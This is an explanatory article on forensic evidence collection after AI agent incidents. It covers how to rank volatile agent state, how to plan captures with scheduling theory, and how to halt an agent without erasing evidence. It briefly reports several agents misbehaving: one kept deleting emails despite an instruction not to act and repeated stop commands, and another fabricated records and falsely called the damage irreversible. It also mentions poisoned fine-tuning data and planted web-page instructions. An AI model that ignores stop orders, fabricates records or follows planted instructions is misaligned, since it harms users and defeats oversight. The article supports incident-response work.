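# Order of volatility for AI agent state: what to capture first after an incident, and what is usually already gone

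## The 2002 rule and the parts of a running agent

The order of volatility is a computer forensics rule for collecting evidence after a security incident, starting with what will disappear soonest and working towards what will last. The term also refers to the ranked list the rule produces for a particular system. For an ordinary server, that list starts with data in the processor and ends with backup archives. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It needs its own list because evidence of why it acted can be in places that an ordinary server does not have, and some of those places disappear when the agent stops.

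If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, closing its window or killing its process is a sensible reaction, but it can destroy the best record of why the agent did it. The disk will show that files are missing, and a log may show which account removed them, but neither will show whether the model was following a user's instruction, an out-of-date note or a sentence that an attacker had planted in a web page. Finding that out requires the text the model received just before it chose to delete the files. If the software saved that text as it went along, closing the window destroys little evidence. Otherwise, the responder (whoever collects evidence after an incident, in-house or external) can see the damage but must guess at the cause.

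### RFC 3227

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) sets out the rule in ten pages for system administrators. It is usually called RFC 3227, after its number in the Request for Comments series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Brezinski and Killalea do not insist that anyone follow it. They wanted to help administrators who choose to preserve evidence of an intrusion do so well enough that it helps to catch the attacker and stands up in court. They also saw that many would not bother, because archiving evidence was still slow in 2002 while reinstalling a machine had become quick. The temptation to skip it is probably stronger with an agent, which an operator can often restart in seconds.

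Their example order for a typical system has seven steps:

1. the processor's registers and cache
2. main memory, along with the routing table, the ARP cache (which matches network addresses to hardware), the list of processes and the kernel's statistics
3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data about the system that sit on other machines
6. the physical configuration and the layout of the network
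7. archival media

An investigator who has to choose between collecting and analysing should collect first, because memory keeps changing while they read the disk for clues. Brezinski and Killalea also ask for signed and dated notes, a record of how far the system's clock is off, and as few changes to the data as possible, including to file access times.

"Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving" also gives a short list of things to avoid, starting with shutting down too early. A shutdown loses much of the evidence, and the attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy more. Collectors should not trust the programs on the affected machine and should bring their own on protected media. They should not run a tool that resets the access time of every file, as some copying programs do. They should also be careful about cutting the network connection, since an attacker may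 have left a "deadman switch" that wipes evidence once the machine is offline. This warning is in tension with the document's collection steps, which call for removing outside avenues for change before collecting anything, so the administrator must judge which danger is greater.

The agent itself is the closest equivalent to an untrusted program. Asking it to explain what it did adds the question and answer to the record under examination, and the answer is new output that may not match what happened earlier.

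### Other orders for the same evidence

Four years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a fuller guide, Special Publication 800-86, with a different order. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) treats live data, which is lost when the power goes off, separately. It recommends capturing network connections first, because they time out or drop, followed by login sessions, memory contents, running processes, open files, network configuration and system time. The list does not include registers.

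SANS, a security training organisation, teaches nearly the same order as the 2002 rule, but gives memory its own step after the routing and process tables, which moves it from second to third. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Live versus post-mortem acquisition*, reports that the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence puts memory first, running processes second and network connections third.

Kent and colleagues point out that nearly every action on a live system alters its volatile data, and that on most systems a tool cannot copy memory without changing some of it. Listing the network connections first therefore overwrites a little memory, while copying memory first may mean losing a connection before the copy finishes. A snapshot, which copies a system's memory, disk or both at one instant, avoids this problem if something outside the machine can take it.

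Kent and colleagues decide what to collect first by weighing a source's volatility, its likely value and the effort of getting it. In a suspected network intrusion, connections and login sessions may be the most valuable sources. In a case of identity theft, it may be the contents of memory, where card numbers can turn up. Brezinski and Killalea call their list an example, and one of their collection steps is to obtain the relevant order of volatility for each system. That is reason enough to work out a separate list for agents, and others have since drawn up rankings for AI systems.

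Neither text seems to have changed since publication. In April 2024 the history page for the IETF's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002) showed the original publication, a clerical indexing entry from 2023 and no revision. A correction that a reader proposed that August, listed in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2024), concerns a dead link in the references. The release notice from NIST (2006), which the agency updated in February 2025, still refers readers to the 2006 edition. Both orders of volatility are therefore older than language-model agents, and a responder has to adapt them to these systems.

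### One request through an agent

An agent consists of at least two programs, often on different machines. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI. The harness builds each request to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and keeps the message history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in enough detail to follow one request from end to end.

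When a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the harness on the user's machine builds a list and sends it to the provider. The list contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the user's standing instructions (which Codex gathers from several sources), the current directory, and finally the request. The provider's server turns the list into one long prompt and adds its own system message.

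That prompt fills part of the context window, which is the text a model receives for one request. The window's maximum length is measured in tokens, the small units into which software splits text, and this limit covers the model's answer as well as its input. The assembled context is the exact content for a particular request. A copy of what the Codex harness sent is very nearly the assembled context but lacks the system message, which the provider controls.

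The model now either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a command, query or other action. Here the tool call is to read the README file. Bolin's example reply also includes a reasoning item, which contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A responder who wants to know why the agent acted can expect to find the summary on the user's machine, but not to be able to read the full reasoning.

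The harness runs the command, adds the reasoning item, the tool call and the output to the history, and sends the whole history to the model again. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary message, in this case that it has added the diagram. If the user complains that something is missing from the diagram, the harness appends the complaint and sends everything again. A single exchange can include hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous run of an agent with one message history.

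### Rebuilding the context for every request

The model keeps nothing between requests. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) identifies this as the critical property of such systems. The client program reassembles the full context on every call, and the provider's inference layer holds no persistent state between calls. Mason measured 857 working sessions with 54,170 calls and 4.45 billion input tokens, or about 63 calls a session and 82,000 tokens a call. Almost all of that text had been sent to the provider before, and 93.5% of the input tokens came from the provider's cache of earlier computation. The cache exists to avoid repeating computation, and a responder should not count on it as a record.

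This repetition helps the responder because the latest request contains the earlier ones. Bolin explains that Codex deliberately keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next so that the cache keeps working. When a user changes the sandbox settings or the approval mode partway through, Codex usually appends a new message instead of editing the old one, so the history also preserves the order in which permissions changed. This holds until compaction, when the harness replaces older messages with a summary to free space. After that, the latest request no longer contains the original text of those messages.

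OpenAI's interface lets a request refer back to an earlier response, which requires the provider to store the data behind that response. The Codex harness avoids this option, mainly so that it can serve customers who have opted for zero data retention. Whether the provider holds anything useful can therefore depend on one setting, which a responder should check early.

The history that the harness keeps can also differ from what the model received. Mason built a program that sits between the harness and the provider, removes stale tool results and leaves a one-line marker for each file it removes. In live use it cut the context by up to 93%, from 5,038 KB to 339 KB, while the harness kept the complete history and had no record of the cuts. A copy of only the harness's history from such a session would include material that the model no longer had when it acted. Mason's program is a research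 prototype, but any intermediary that edits requests creates the same discrepancy.

A responder can often rebuild most of the context window from the harness's history, as long as the harness is still running and nothing has cut that history. So the context doesn't belong beside registers and cache at the top of the 2002 list. Mason likens the context window to a processor's cache, but his comparison is about scarce space.

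Some of the context comes from files that stay on disk after a session ends, but those files are a poor guide to what the model read. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Memorix* how a harness inserts some rule files in full before the work starts, applies others only once the agent opens a particular folder, and lists some documents by name until the model asks for them. They tested how much the loading method matters with nine tasks that each depended on one written rule, running each task four times per arrangement. In three of the tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code obeyed the rule in all twelve runs when the rules were in a file named CLAUDE.md. When they renamed the file AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores, without changing its text, the agent obeyed in none of the twelve.

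Zhang and colleagues conclude that current memory systems keep no record of the assembled input, so nobody can trace a failure precisely or replay it. They were promoting a replacement, and their own survey of existing tools weakens the claim a little, since some frameworks save a run's messages and tool outputs at each step. They criticize these records because later tasks cannot reuse them. An investigator needs a record of one run, so that objection does not apply, provided that someone had switched the recording on.

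### Where each thing sits

The sandbox is the isolated container or small virtual machine where an agent's code runs. A scratchpad file is one the agent writes for itself, such as notes, plans or drafts. The transcript is the harness's saved record of a session's messages and tool calls. A vector store is a database that holds text with numerical representations of it, so that an agent can retrieve passages by similarity. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for messages between agents and tool servers, which may belong to a third party.

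| Place | What it may hold | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the provider's system message, readable reasoning, any stored responses | the provider |
| Harness process | current message history, latest request, credentials in use | whoever controls the machine, while the process runs |
| Sandbox | running commands, temporary files, scratchpad files | whoever hosts the sandbox |
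| Disk of the harness's machine | transcript, settings, rule files | whoever controls the machine |
| Remote services | vector store, MCP servers' own logs | the operator of each service |

In Codex the sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool, as Bolin notes, and tools from MCP servers run outside it with whatever protections their makers supplied. Even a perfect copy of the sandbox could therefore contain no trace of the harmful action. MCP servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a session, so the list captured after an incident may differ from the one in the agent's context when it acted.

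The right-hand column concerns reachability, meaning whether a given responder can obtain a piece of evidence at all, however long it lasts. The 2002 order has no step for checking this. Kent and colleagues come closer. They warn that getting copies of an internet provider's records typically requires a court order, and they advise looking for a second source of the same data when the first is out of reach. If a vendor hosts the harness as well as the model, a customer may be able to get little more than a transcript on a web page, even if the rest of the evidence is fresh.

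When several devices are involved, Brezinski and Killalea suggest splitting the team to collect from them in parallel, while working step by step on each one. A single misbehaving agent can call for this, because its state may be spread across several devices. Each place in the table may also keep its own clock, so the notes need to include each clock's offset from universal time.

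## Ranking agent state by how quickly it is lost

Two rankings published in the summer of 2026 adapt the 2002 rule to AI systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes nine layers for AI systems in general, including ones that are not agents. *First Hours*, a playbook for the four hours after an agent does something harmful, has an order with seven rows. It comes from AI Investigations, a website with open resources for people who look into AI incidents.

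Neither ranking has been field-tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations. AI Investigations based its playbook on the public record of incidents, describes it as "not yet battle-tested" and asks readers to report what broke. For now, the best available check is to compare the two rankings with each other and with how agents work.

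### Nine layers for any AI system

Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from RFC 3227, but they rank the stages of running and building a model instead of storage media. Their order begins with the chip that computes an answer and ends with the data that trained the model.

| Layer, most volatile first | Contents | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | intermediate results on the graphics chip, including the key-value cache that a model reuses as it generates text | instrumentation that someone installed beforehand; with current tools, recovery is mostly an aspiration |
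| 2. Assembled context | the full prompt, system prompt and retrieved text for one request | logging or interception where the model runs; otherwise the context usually goes with the request |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | requests, responses and outgoing tool calls | a network capture or proxy that is already running |
| 4. Host memory | the state of the serving process and the agent's harness | a memory image, and software to interpret it, which is still poor |
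| 5. Serving and inference logs | requests, responses, routing decisions | whether anyone switched logging on |
| 6. Vector store | the stored text and its numerical representations | a copy made before the contents change |
| 7. Agent traces and agent memory | saved records of actions, accumulated notes | a harness that saves them |
| 8. Checkpoints and weights | the model's trained parameters | possession of the model |
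| 9. Training data and lineage | the data and process that produced the model | the original developer, in most cases |

### Seven rows for the first four hours

AI Investigations wrote its order for a responder who may be alone at 3 a.m. with no background in machine learning. Each row has a label for how long the evidence lasts:

1. the live session and its context window (dies with the process)
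2. process memory (dies with the process)
3. the agent's local files, including session logs, memory files, vector stores and the workspace (until "cleanup")
4. the provider's records (perhaps 30 days or less)
5. records at the services the agent used (varies, and some go fast)
6. what the agent left in the world, such as posts, emails and published code (until someone takes it down, or forever)
7. the accounts of the people involved (memory fades within days)

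The labels are more useful than the numbers. By the labels, people's accounts should come before the provider's records, because memories fade within days while the records may last for weeks. AI Investigations does tell the operator and any witnesses to immediately write down what happened, before they compare notes and preferably before they read the agent's output. They can do that while the responder copies files, so the low position of their accounts in the ranking does little harm if the responder remembers to ask them early.

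### Where the two orders differ

Dehghantanha and Homayoun put accelerator memory at the top of their order, but the playbook leaves it out. That makes sense for most responders, because the chip is usually in the provider's data centre and another request may overwrite its memory within moments. The model computes the key-value cache from the context, so a provider that still has the text and the same weights can recompute it, at least approximately.

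Both orders place the context near the top but differ on when it disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tie its lifetime to the request, which may last seconds, while AI Investigations ties it to the process, which may run for days. The process is the better guide for an agent like Codex because the harness keeps the history in memory and resends it with every request. Host memory therefore contains most of the context, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank two places higher, and a responder can capture both by exporting the session or copying the harness's memory.

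Their order is still right about the exact assembled context, because the harness keeps no trace of the provider's system message or of any cuts made by an intermediary such as Mason's. Unless someone logged the request, proof of exactly what the model received is lost when the request ends. It is therefore practical to treat that proof separately from the conversation's text, which lasts until the process ends or the harness compacts it.

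Host memory may also contain the only copy of the text. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of programs that run language models on a user's own computer, captured live memory during chats because memory often contains prompts and other data that never reach the disk. If the harness writes a transcript as it goes, copying its memory is less urgent.

AI Investigations ranks the live session above process memory even though it gives them the same lifetime, probably because the session takes less effort to capture. Anyone can take screenshots or export a session, but copying a process's memory takes some skill, and AI Investigations advises responders without that skill to move on. Kent and colleagues gave the same weight to effort in 2006.

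The two orders also disagree about the agent's own records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put traces and agent memory seventh, below the logs and the vector store. That works if the harness saves the records to a company database, but it is too low for an agent in a hosted sandbox, because the host may delete the notes, drafts and tool output when the session ends, long before any log rotates. The vector store will probably still be there the next day, although its contents may have changed.

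AI Investigations groups the workspace with the other local files and places them third, which is more accurate for such an agent. But "until cleanup" may mean a few seconds if the cleanup is automatic. Neither order gives a hosted sandbox its own place or ranks cached credentials as evidence. AI Investigations covers credentials in an inventory of the agent's access, which comes after the preservation steps. A token that exists only in process memory disappears with the process, so a responder should add it near the top of the order.

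Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat logs as one layer, while AI Investigations divides them among the local machine, the provider and outside services. The division is useful because each holder has its own retention period and procedure for releasing records. A log may also survive without the text a responder needs. Microsoft's *Reconstructing AI activity investigations* (2026) describes telemetry for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services as "metadata-first", meaning it starts with who used the system, when, and which resources were involved.

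Model weights are at the durable end of the ranking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe them as relatively stable, which is true for whoever holds them. A customer has only a model name, and the provider may silently change the model behind it. To address this problem, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version that produced it. Until providers offer one, AI Investigations recommends recording the model name, version, endpoint, framework version and settings immediately, because within weeks nobody may be able to establish what was running. This should come early in any collection because it takes only about a minute.

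### The inversion of volatility and reachability

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's order leads them to a broader conclusion that they call the volatility-reachability inversion. The evidence that disappears fastest is often available only if someone set up logging before the incident. The most durable evidence, such as weights and training data, usually remains with the provider. The people harmed first may therefore have the least access to the evidence that would explain the harm.

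They illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an outside company's agent, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect the logs, prompts, vector store and tool records, but not the model. The provider also has the weights and the fine-tuning data (the examples used in a later round of training), and it traces the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence. A regulator has only the reported outputs and whatever the firm supplies. By the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model, so the regulator can show that the agent behaved badly but not why.

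The pattern is real, but "inversion" doesn't quite describe it, because for the firm in this example evidence is hard to reach at both ends of the order and easiest to reach in the middle, where the logs, stores and traces are. Durable evidence is also more useful in this example because the cause was poisoned training data. If an attacker had planted an instruction in a web page, the assembled context would probably be enough to identify the cause, and the weights would add little.

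The inversion is weaker still when the harness runs on the responder's own machine, because the responder can capture the volatile conversation without advance logging while the process is running. It is strongest when a vendor hosts everything and the customer sees only a web page.

A responder should therefore rule out what they cannot reach before sorting the rest by volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise recommend establishing the level of access, listing the artifacts within reach, and then applying the order. They also recommend that an outside investigator ask the provider for evidence early, since a later model update makes the behaviour harder to reproduce. An unlogged request cannot be recovered after an incident, so preserving the most volatile state depends on logging set up beforehand. Article 12 of the EU AI Act may eventually help, since it requires high-risk systems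 to record events automatically, although many agents will fall outside that category.

### Loss by clock and loss by event

Both orders rank evidence by how long it lasts, but neither separates evidence that expires on a schedule from evidence that disappears when a particular event occurs.

Some agent state is lost when a time limit runs out. Log files rotate, access tokens expire, network connections time out, and email services empty their trash folders after about 30 days. A responder can look up or estimate the time left and can sometimes extend it. AI Investigations recommends sending the provider a preservation request on the first day, naming the account and time window and asking for longer retention.

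Some events erase agent state at times that can't be known in advance. The host may delete the sandbox when a session ends, a harness may compact its history, or a colleague may restart the machine to resume work. An agent suspended on Friday may still have its whole conversation in memory on Monday if the machine stays on, but a restart one minute after the incident may erase it.

*Agent Incident Forensics* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives an example of how events accumulate. Six days after a refund appears on their account, a customer complains that they never requested it. By then, people have edited the prompt four times, the company has switched model providers to cut costs, and someone has rebuilt the agent's document retrieval index. The harness has also trimmed the conversation to fit a smaller context window. The audit log shows which agent issued the refund, but the company cannot tell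 why. Six days is well within many retention periods, and all of these losses came from changes to the system rather than from data expiring.

Events matter more for agents than for ordinary servers partly because the record of an agent's reasons is often tied to a process or a session. An agent can also cause the loss by working, since each tool call adds text to the context. A busy agent therefore reaches compaction sooner than an idle one and may lose its original instructions while it is still causing harm. In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw assistant software bulk-deleted emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction not to act. Compaction is the most often cited cause, but AI Investigations notes that this explanation is the operator's own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined.

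People also cause many of these events, often through normal fixes such as closing the window, restarting the agent or deploying a corrected prompt. A responder who arrives late should therefore ask both how long ago the incident was and what has happened to the system since.

A responder can often prevent losses caused by events, for example by postponing a deployment, turning off an automatic cleanup or asking colleagues to leave the machine alone. Suspending the agent's process delays its exit and any further compaction, but tokens still expire and remote logs still age.

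### The rule as a scheduling problem

The 2002 rule gives an order of collection but does not help a responder decide what to abandon when time is short. Scheduling theory, which studies how to fit jobs onto machines, has exact answers to a simplified version of that problem. Neither ranking uses the theory, which was not developed for evidence collection. The analysis below applies its known results to that subject.

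Suppose one responder captures one item at a time, starting at time zero. Each item *j* takes time *p<sub>j</sub>* to capture and disappears at its deadline *d<sub>j</sub>*. The responder saves an item if its capture finishes by its deadline.

#### When there is enough time

If some order of work meets every deadline, then doing the work with the earliest deadline first also meets them all. J. R. Jackson published this result in 1955, and *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) includes a short proof.

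The proof works by swapping adjacent captures. Suppose the responder saves everything but captures A immediately before B, even though B has the earlier deadline. If A starts at time *t*, then B finishes at *t* + *p<sub>A</sub>* + *p<sub>B</sub>*. B is saved, so this is no later than *d<sub>B</sub>*, which is earlier than *d<sub>A</sub>*. If the responder captures B first instead, B finishes sooner and is still saved. A finishes when B used to finish, which is before A's deadline, so A is also saved. The timing of the other captures doesn't change. Repeating the swap wherever a later deadline comes directly before an earlier one eventually puts all the items in deadline order, with everything still saved.

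Capturing state in order of volatility is the same as scheduling by earliest deadline first. Jackson's result therefore justifies the 2002 rule whenever there is enough time to save everything. To follow the rule, the responder needs to know which item will disappear next, but not how long any capture will take.

Capture times are still useful for checking whether there is enough time to save everything. The responder goes through the items in deadline order, adding up the capture times and comparing the running total with each item's deadline. One person can save everything if and only if the running total never exceeds a deadline, which follows from a result proved in *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* (Menezes and Plaxton, 2026).

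#### When there is not enough time

Deadline order can do badly when the check shows there isn't time to capture everything, because it puts the next item to disappear first, however long that item takes to capture. Suppose a memory copy takes nine minutes and must finish by minute ten, while four file copies take two minutes each and must finish by minute eleven. A responder who starts with the memory copy has time to save only one of the files. Skipping the memory copy would save all four.

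The same problem arises in computers that must finish tasks on time. *Competitive On-Line Scheduling* describes earliest-deadline-first scheduling as optimal for a single processor that can keep up with its work, but poor under overload. One missed deadline can lead to another, which *Value vs Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* calls the domino effect. A responder can cause the same effect by continuing a capture that is already too late while other items expire.

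The Moore-Hodgson procedure saves the largest possible number of items. J. M. Moore published it in 1968 and credited it to T. J. Hodgson. Applied to evidence, it works like this:

1. Sort the items by deadline.
2. Add them to a list one at a time, keeping a running total of the capture times.
3. Whenever the total exceeds the deadline of the item just added, strike out the item on the list with the longest capture time, which may be the new one.
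4. Capture the items that remain on the list in deadline order.

The responder only has to strike out one item each time, because that item takes at least as long as the new one. The total time returns to its previous level or lower, and no capture already on the list finishes later than before. Moore did not separately prove that the final list is the longest possible, but others later published several proofs. Eugene Lawler's chapter in Lenstra and Shmoys shows that after each step the list has as many items as any workable selection from those considered so far. The list also takes no more time than any other workable selection of that size, which leaves the most time for later items.

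Moore's own method may be easier to do by hand. The responder goes through the items from quickest to slowest to capture, keeping each one if the list still passes the running-total check. Menezes and Plaxton explain that this also gives the largest number of items in the least total time. With either method, the responder should try the struck-out items after capturing the rest, in case they have outlasted their estimated deadlines.

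For an agent, these methods tend to favour session exports and copies of small files, and to drop full images of memory or disk. AI Investigations likewise advises against spending the first hour learning how to copy process memory.

#### Unequal value

If one item matters more than the rest, the goal should be to save the most important evidence rather than the most items. A single assembled context may explain an incident that ten server logs would not. Lawler illustrates the difficulty with a story about two of the book's authors circling an airport in fog, among planes that were running out of fuel. Choosing a landing order that minimised the number of crashes was easy, but minimising the number of deaths was NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

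Evidence lists are usually short enough to avoid most of this difficulty. Ten items allow only 1,024 selections, so a simple script can check them all and keep the most valuable. It is harder to assign a value to evidence before anyone has read it. Moore-Hodgson also finds the most valuable selection if a quicker capture is never worth less than a slower one.

If the responder knows only that some items are essential, they can list those first, as long as they all fit. They can then go through the others from quickest to slowest and keep each one that still fits.

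#### Uncertain deadlines

Lenstra and Shmoys limit most of their book to problems in which all the data are known in advance. State lost at a set time comes close to this, but state lost when some event occurs does not. A cautious responder might use the earliest plausible time of the event as the deadline for capturing the state. This moves the capture up in Jackson's order but can make Moore-Hodgson drop it. If copying a process's memory takes nine minutes and the responder assumes the process could end in five, Moore-Hodgson drops the copy, even though the process might run for days. Where possible, preventing the event is better than guessing when it will happen.

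If a responder discovers new items during the collection, the deadline rule still applies, and the responder switches to the known item with the earliest deadline. This meets every deadline if any order could, even though the responder doesn't know what will turn up later, but only if captures can be paused and resumed. Many file copies allow this, but a paused copy of a running program's memory will mix data from different moments.

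#### Captures that change other deadlines

The theory assumes that each capture takes the same time regardless of order, and that no capture affects another item's deadline. Both assumptions fail for agents. Copying memory overwrites some of it, and asking the agent a question adds text that may trigger compaction.

Scheduling theory covers one kind of dependence, in which one capture must come before another. Suppose the responder needs an account identifier from the transcript before asking the provider to preserve its logs. The transcript's deadline becomes the earlier of its own deadline and the logs' deadline minus the time the request will take, or min(*d<sub>j</sub>*, *d<sub>k</sub>* − *p<sub>k</sub>*), where *j* is the transcript and *k* is the request. The responder can then sort by deadline as before.

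The responder has to revise the ranking after any action that changes how soon state will be lost. Stopping the agent has the largest effect, because killing the process immediately destroys its memory and any unsaved conversation, while suspending it usually gives the responder more time to capture them.

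## Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials without erasing evidence

How a responder stops an agent largely determines what evidence is left to collect. AI Investigations ranks four options from mildest to most severe: revoke the agent's access at the services it uses, disconnect the network, suspend the process, and kill it. Each option stops more than the one before and destroys more evidence, so the responder should choose the mildest one that ends the harm. This order is a good default, but the milder options also carry risks, since a revoked key can make a harness exit and a paused container can trigger an automatic restart.

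| Measure | Harm it stops | Context | Process memory | Sandbox | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | actions that need those credentials | stays, but grows and may compact | stays, but keeps changing | keeps running | may stay open with the old permissions |
| Cut the network | remote actions, plus model requests if the model is remote | stays unless the harness exits | stays unless the harness exits | keeps running; a remote host may end the session | stall, then time out |
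| Suspend or pause | whatever the frozen processes were doing | stays as it was | stays as it was | stays, while the host's timers run | last until the other side gives up |
| Kill | whatever the killed processes were doing | only saved text remains | disappears | files may remain until cleanup | close immediately |

### Revoking access at the services

A responder revokes the agent's credentials at the email, cloud, code-hosting or payment service, and can do so from any machine, even when a vendor hosts the agent. The agent's next call to that service then fails.

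Memory stays fully preserved at this rung of the ladder only briefly, because the agent is still running. The model's next output may be a call to a different account or tool, and every attempt adds text that brings compaction closer. An agent with shell access can also keep deleting local files. If the responder can reach the process, they should suspend it soon after this step.

Revocation can also take effect late. Some services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the system that issued it. A database or remote login usually checks the password or key only when a connection opens, so revoking it leaves existing connections open. A bulk deletion that the service has already accepted may still finish. The responder should close open sessions separately if the service allows it, and watch the service's activity log until the agent's entries stop.

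Revoking the key that the harness uses to reach the model provider prevents further model output, but some harnesses exit when the provider rejects their key, and any unsaved history is lost. It is safer to revoke this key only after the responder has exported the session or suspended the process.

If the agent runs on the responder's own machine, suspending it first is often better than following the ladder's order, because freezing a process takes seconds, while finding and revoking a dozen grants can take half an hour. The responder still has to revoke the agent's credentials afterward, because sub-agents on other machines, or anyone who has copied a token, can keep using them.

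### Cutting the network

Disconnecting the machine blocks every remote service, including any the responder doesn't know about, but it doesn't protect local files. AI Investigations expects the agent to keep running with its local state intact, which is right if the model runs on the same machine. If a provider hosts the model, disconnecting also blocks model requests, and the harness will typically retry a few times, then wait for the user or exit.

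A firewall that rejects packets gives the harness an immediate error, while one that silently drops them leaves the harness waiting for a timeout, which may take minutes. Dropping packets is therefore better if the responder needs time to export the session. The responder should also exempt their own remote connection from the block, or they will lock themselves out.

Before disconnecting, the responder should save a list of open connections and a copy of any network capture that is already running.

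Disconnecting the harness from a sandbox on another machine can destroy evidence, much like the deadman switch that Brezinski and Killalea warned about. The sandbox's host may treat the lost connection as the end of the session and start its routine cleanup. A responder who doesn't know how the host behaves should copy the sandbox's files before disconnecting the harness.

### Suspending the process or pausing the sandbox

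On Linux and macOS, `kill -STOP` followed by a process number freezes that process without ending it and leaves its memory intact. The program cannot ignore the signal, and a frozen harness cannot compact its history.

The command freezes only the process that the responder names. If the harness has started a shell command that is deleting a directory, the deletion continues even after the harness is frozen. The responder should list the harness's child processes and freeze them too, starting with the one doing the damage.

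Pausing a container avoids this problem because the container software freezes everything inside it at once. But a harness outside the container keeps running. It gets no reply to its commands and may start a new sandbox to replace the one that seems to have failed, so the responder has to freeze the harness too.

A pause only buys time for a capture, and the methods for copying a paused sandbox have their own section below.

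### What a pause can set off

Supervising software may restart a paused agent because the agent appears to have failed. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, can check whether each container still responds. With the default settings for these checks, it runs one every ten seconds and restarts the container after three failures in a row. A responder who pauses an agent there may have only about half a minute before a restart clears its memory and sometimes its logs. Docker on its own only marks an unresponsive container as unhealthy, but cloud services that replace unhealthy machines can cause the same loss.

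Editing the Kubernetes deployment to remove the health check makes things worse. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the check on a running container, so it replaces the running containers with new ones.

What works depends on which process answers the check:

- If a separate process answers it, the responder can freeze the agent's process alone.
- If the agent's own process answers it, the responder can leave the agent running, block its network traffic and copy its memory. The copy freezes the process only briefly.

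A responder can also change the container's labels so that the deployment stops managing it. Later changes to the deployment won't affect the container, but its health checks will continue. Kubernetes will start a replacement, possibly another copy of the misbehaving agent, so the responder should then scale the deployment to zero.

Hosted sandboxes often have an idle limit and a maximum lifetime, both timed by the host. A frozen process produces no activity, so freezing it may start the idle countdown. The responder should extend the limits before freezing the process if the host allows it. Some hosts have their own pause function, but the responder needs to find out how long they keep a paused sandbox.

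Pausing an agent that takes its work from a queue could lead another agent to repeat the harmful task, unless someone pauses the queue as well. When a worker doesn't finish a task in time, the queue makes it available to other workers. Amazon SQS does this after 30 seconds by default.

A long pause of the harness usually breaks any model request in progress. The operating system keeps receiving the provider's reply until its buffer is full, and eventually the provider closes the connection. The part that has arrived may still be in the operating system's memory, which a copy of the harness's memory alone won't include. If the harness resumes, it may send the request again and get a different reply, which could lead to a different action, so the responder should finish copying before letting the process run again. They should also write down when the pause began so that the provider can look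 for the interrupted request.

### Killing the process

Killing the harness destroys its memory and closes its connections, but how the responder kills it affects what remains on disk. An ordinary termination request lets the program run its shutdown steps, which might save the transcript or delete the sandbox. A forced kill skips those steps. If there is time, the responder should copy the transcript and working files first. Otherwise a forced kill is probably the safer guess, because it leaves the files already on disk as they were.

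Commands that the harness started may keep running after either kind of kill, with no harness left to record their output. Killing the whole container stops them too. The container's disk usually remains until someone removes the container, but an operator may have set the container to be deleted as soon as it stops.

AI Investigations tells the responder to photograph or screenshot the screen before killing anything, if possible, and to record the exact time and who made the decision. On a system that allows core dumps (files containing a process's memory), the `kill -ABRT` command can end the process and save its memory in one step. Many systems turn core dumps off, so it helps to check this setting before an incident.

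In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process at the machine. Killing the process ended the deletions but probably also destroyed the best evidence of what compaction had removed from the agent's context. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox might have stopped the deletions while keeping the session in memory.

An agent may leave things running elsewhere after its process has stopped. The playbook lists scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud deployments, new accounts or keys, and webhooks (addresses that a service contacts automatically when something happens). The responder should copy the settings of each before removing it, since they may show what the agent was set up to do next.

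### Questioning the agent

AI Investigations advises against asking the agent early on why it did what it did, as many people are first inclined to do, because the answer can contaminate both the record and the responder's memory of events.

Questioning the agent adds the question and its answer to the history. The model may also make tool calls before it answers, such as reading log files, which adds more text and can change the files' access times. If the agent still has its permissions, it could take another harmful action in response.

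The added text can also trigger compaction. Suppose a harness compacts its history at 160,000 tokens and the session has reached 158,000. A question that makes the agent read a 3,000-token log pushes the session over the limit, and compaction may remove the instruction the responder was asking about.

The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of the cause. Because the model keeps nothing between requests, it produces the explanation from the text in its current context, including any earlier reasoning that the harness sends back. After a 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the damage was irreversible. The second claim was false, and the agent had also fabricated records.

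The playbook therefore treats everything an agent outputs as an exhibit to examine, never as testimony, which depends on a witness who remembers the event and can answer for what they say. The responder should record the time, the exact question and the model version with each output. An agent's explanation can still provide leads. If it mentions a scheduled job, for example, the responder can look for one.

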